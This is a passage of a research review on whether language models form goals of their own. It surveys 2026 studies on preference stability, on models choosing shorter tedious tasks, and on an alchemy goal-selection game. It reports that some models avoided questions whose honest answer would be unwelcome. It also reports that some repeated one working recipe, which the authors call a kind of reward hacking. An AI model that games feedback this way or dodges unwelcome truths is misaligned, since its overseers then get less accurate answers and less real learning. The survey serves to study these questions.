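If a model has a goal of its own, that goal should persist when the instructions change. By that standard, the broad preferences, such as saving lives over receiving money, look fairly stable, but the surprising ones look much less so. Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models, was the least. We would expect the opposite if capability brought fixed preferences of that kind, though five models are too few to establish a trend. More capable models may just be better at writing what a school essay or a Reddit post calls for. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the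 preferences changed or only the models' guesses about what users expected.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can answer "I would prefer the parrot" without facing any consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models from ten providers start work on whatever they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, even when both required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between the difference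 and a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't reason, it was 0.58, which could more easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they most preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when they can write anything. Given free time, the models mostly wrote reflective essays on subjects like memory and attention; another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When they had access to a computer and the web, their choices were more varied. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models did more with their free time.

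These preferences are better candidates for the models' own goals than the exchange rates, because the models acted on them and companies had little reason to train them in. A company that sells an AI for office work would presumably not want it to dislike alphabetising. But people find alphabetising dull too, and models may have picked up the dislike from what people write. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell where the preferences came from, because they had no access to versions of the models from before their training as assistants.

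Wang and colleagues also confirmed that circular preferences become rarer as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.67 for the questions. Position bias may explain some of this. Several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, and if the order is random, this habit makes their choices partly random and therefore circular. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep them in, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring consistency, but a model can stop always picking option A without gaining a goal.

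### Which potion to brew

In these experiments, each choice ended once the model had made it or done the task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose goals over a longer period. In its game, the player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions as a goal on each turn, then tries to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients in the right order. After some practice, the player has 144 turns to use on any of the potions, followed by a surprise test on all six.

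The researchers compared 175 people with four general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5) and with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times.

People gradually learned several recipes and then often practised them in rotation, although nobody paid them to learn any. They brewed the right potion 40% of the time during the game and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the game but worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it.

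A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, so a player who tries them in turn and then repeats the one that works will fail at most 11 times in 144 turns, a success rate of at least 92%. In the test, the same player knows one recipe and has to guess the other five, so they can expect to get less than a quarter of the six right. Their decisions are therefore excellent for brewing potions but poor for learning how to brew them.

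Molinaro and colleagues describe the repetition as a kind of reward hacking, since it earns positive feedback without much learning. But the game left the objective open, so repeating a recipe doesn't show that a model lacked a goal, as it may have had a different one from most people. Gemini, Claude and Centaur also favoured whichever potion came first on the list, which is better evidence against a goal, because a player who wanted a particular potion would look for it wherever it was.

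Gemini 2.5 Pro was otherwise the most like people, and it learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Runs of the same model varied much less than individual people did. Telling models to reason step by step or to act like human participants didn't change the overall results much, although reasoning somewhat reduced the drop in GPT-5's and Qwen3's test scores.

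The game lets models choose their own goals, but the prompt still tells them to choose one. The comparison also covers only five models of roughly the same generation, so it can't show whether goal selection changes with capability.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Wanting something in Soares's sense requires more than choosing it, but Wang and colleagues' models only had to name the task they preferred. We would learn more from a test that made the preferred outcome difficult to reach.

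The evidence is mixed. Preferred prizes made no detectable difference in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferences and behaviour in strategic games. Models' answers to questions designed to measure preferences suggested more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their moves did.

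On the other side, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is closer than essay quality to what Soares means by wanting. A model may write about as well as it can whatever the prize, but still differ in how soon it gives up. The models were still given their goal in the donation task, so this result resembles the planner with a weak preference for one café. Something besides the request affected how hard the models worked, but they weren't pursuing a project of their own.

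Models' preferences seem to become more definite as capability rises, at least on some measures, but there is little evidence that more capable models work harder to satisfy them. This is a weaker pattern than Soares predicted. The evidence also doesn't show whether the cause is skill at long tasks, as Soares thinks, or general competence, as Christiano thinks. Mazeika and colleagues ranked models mainly by their scores on a test of general knowledge, and Wang and colleagues by a general index of capability. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that have similar knowledge but differ in how long a task they can finish.
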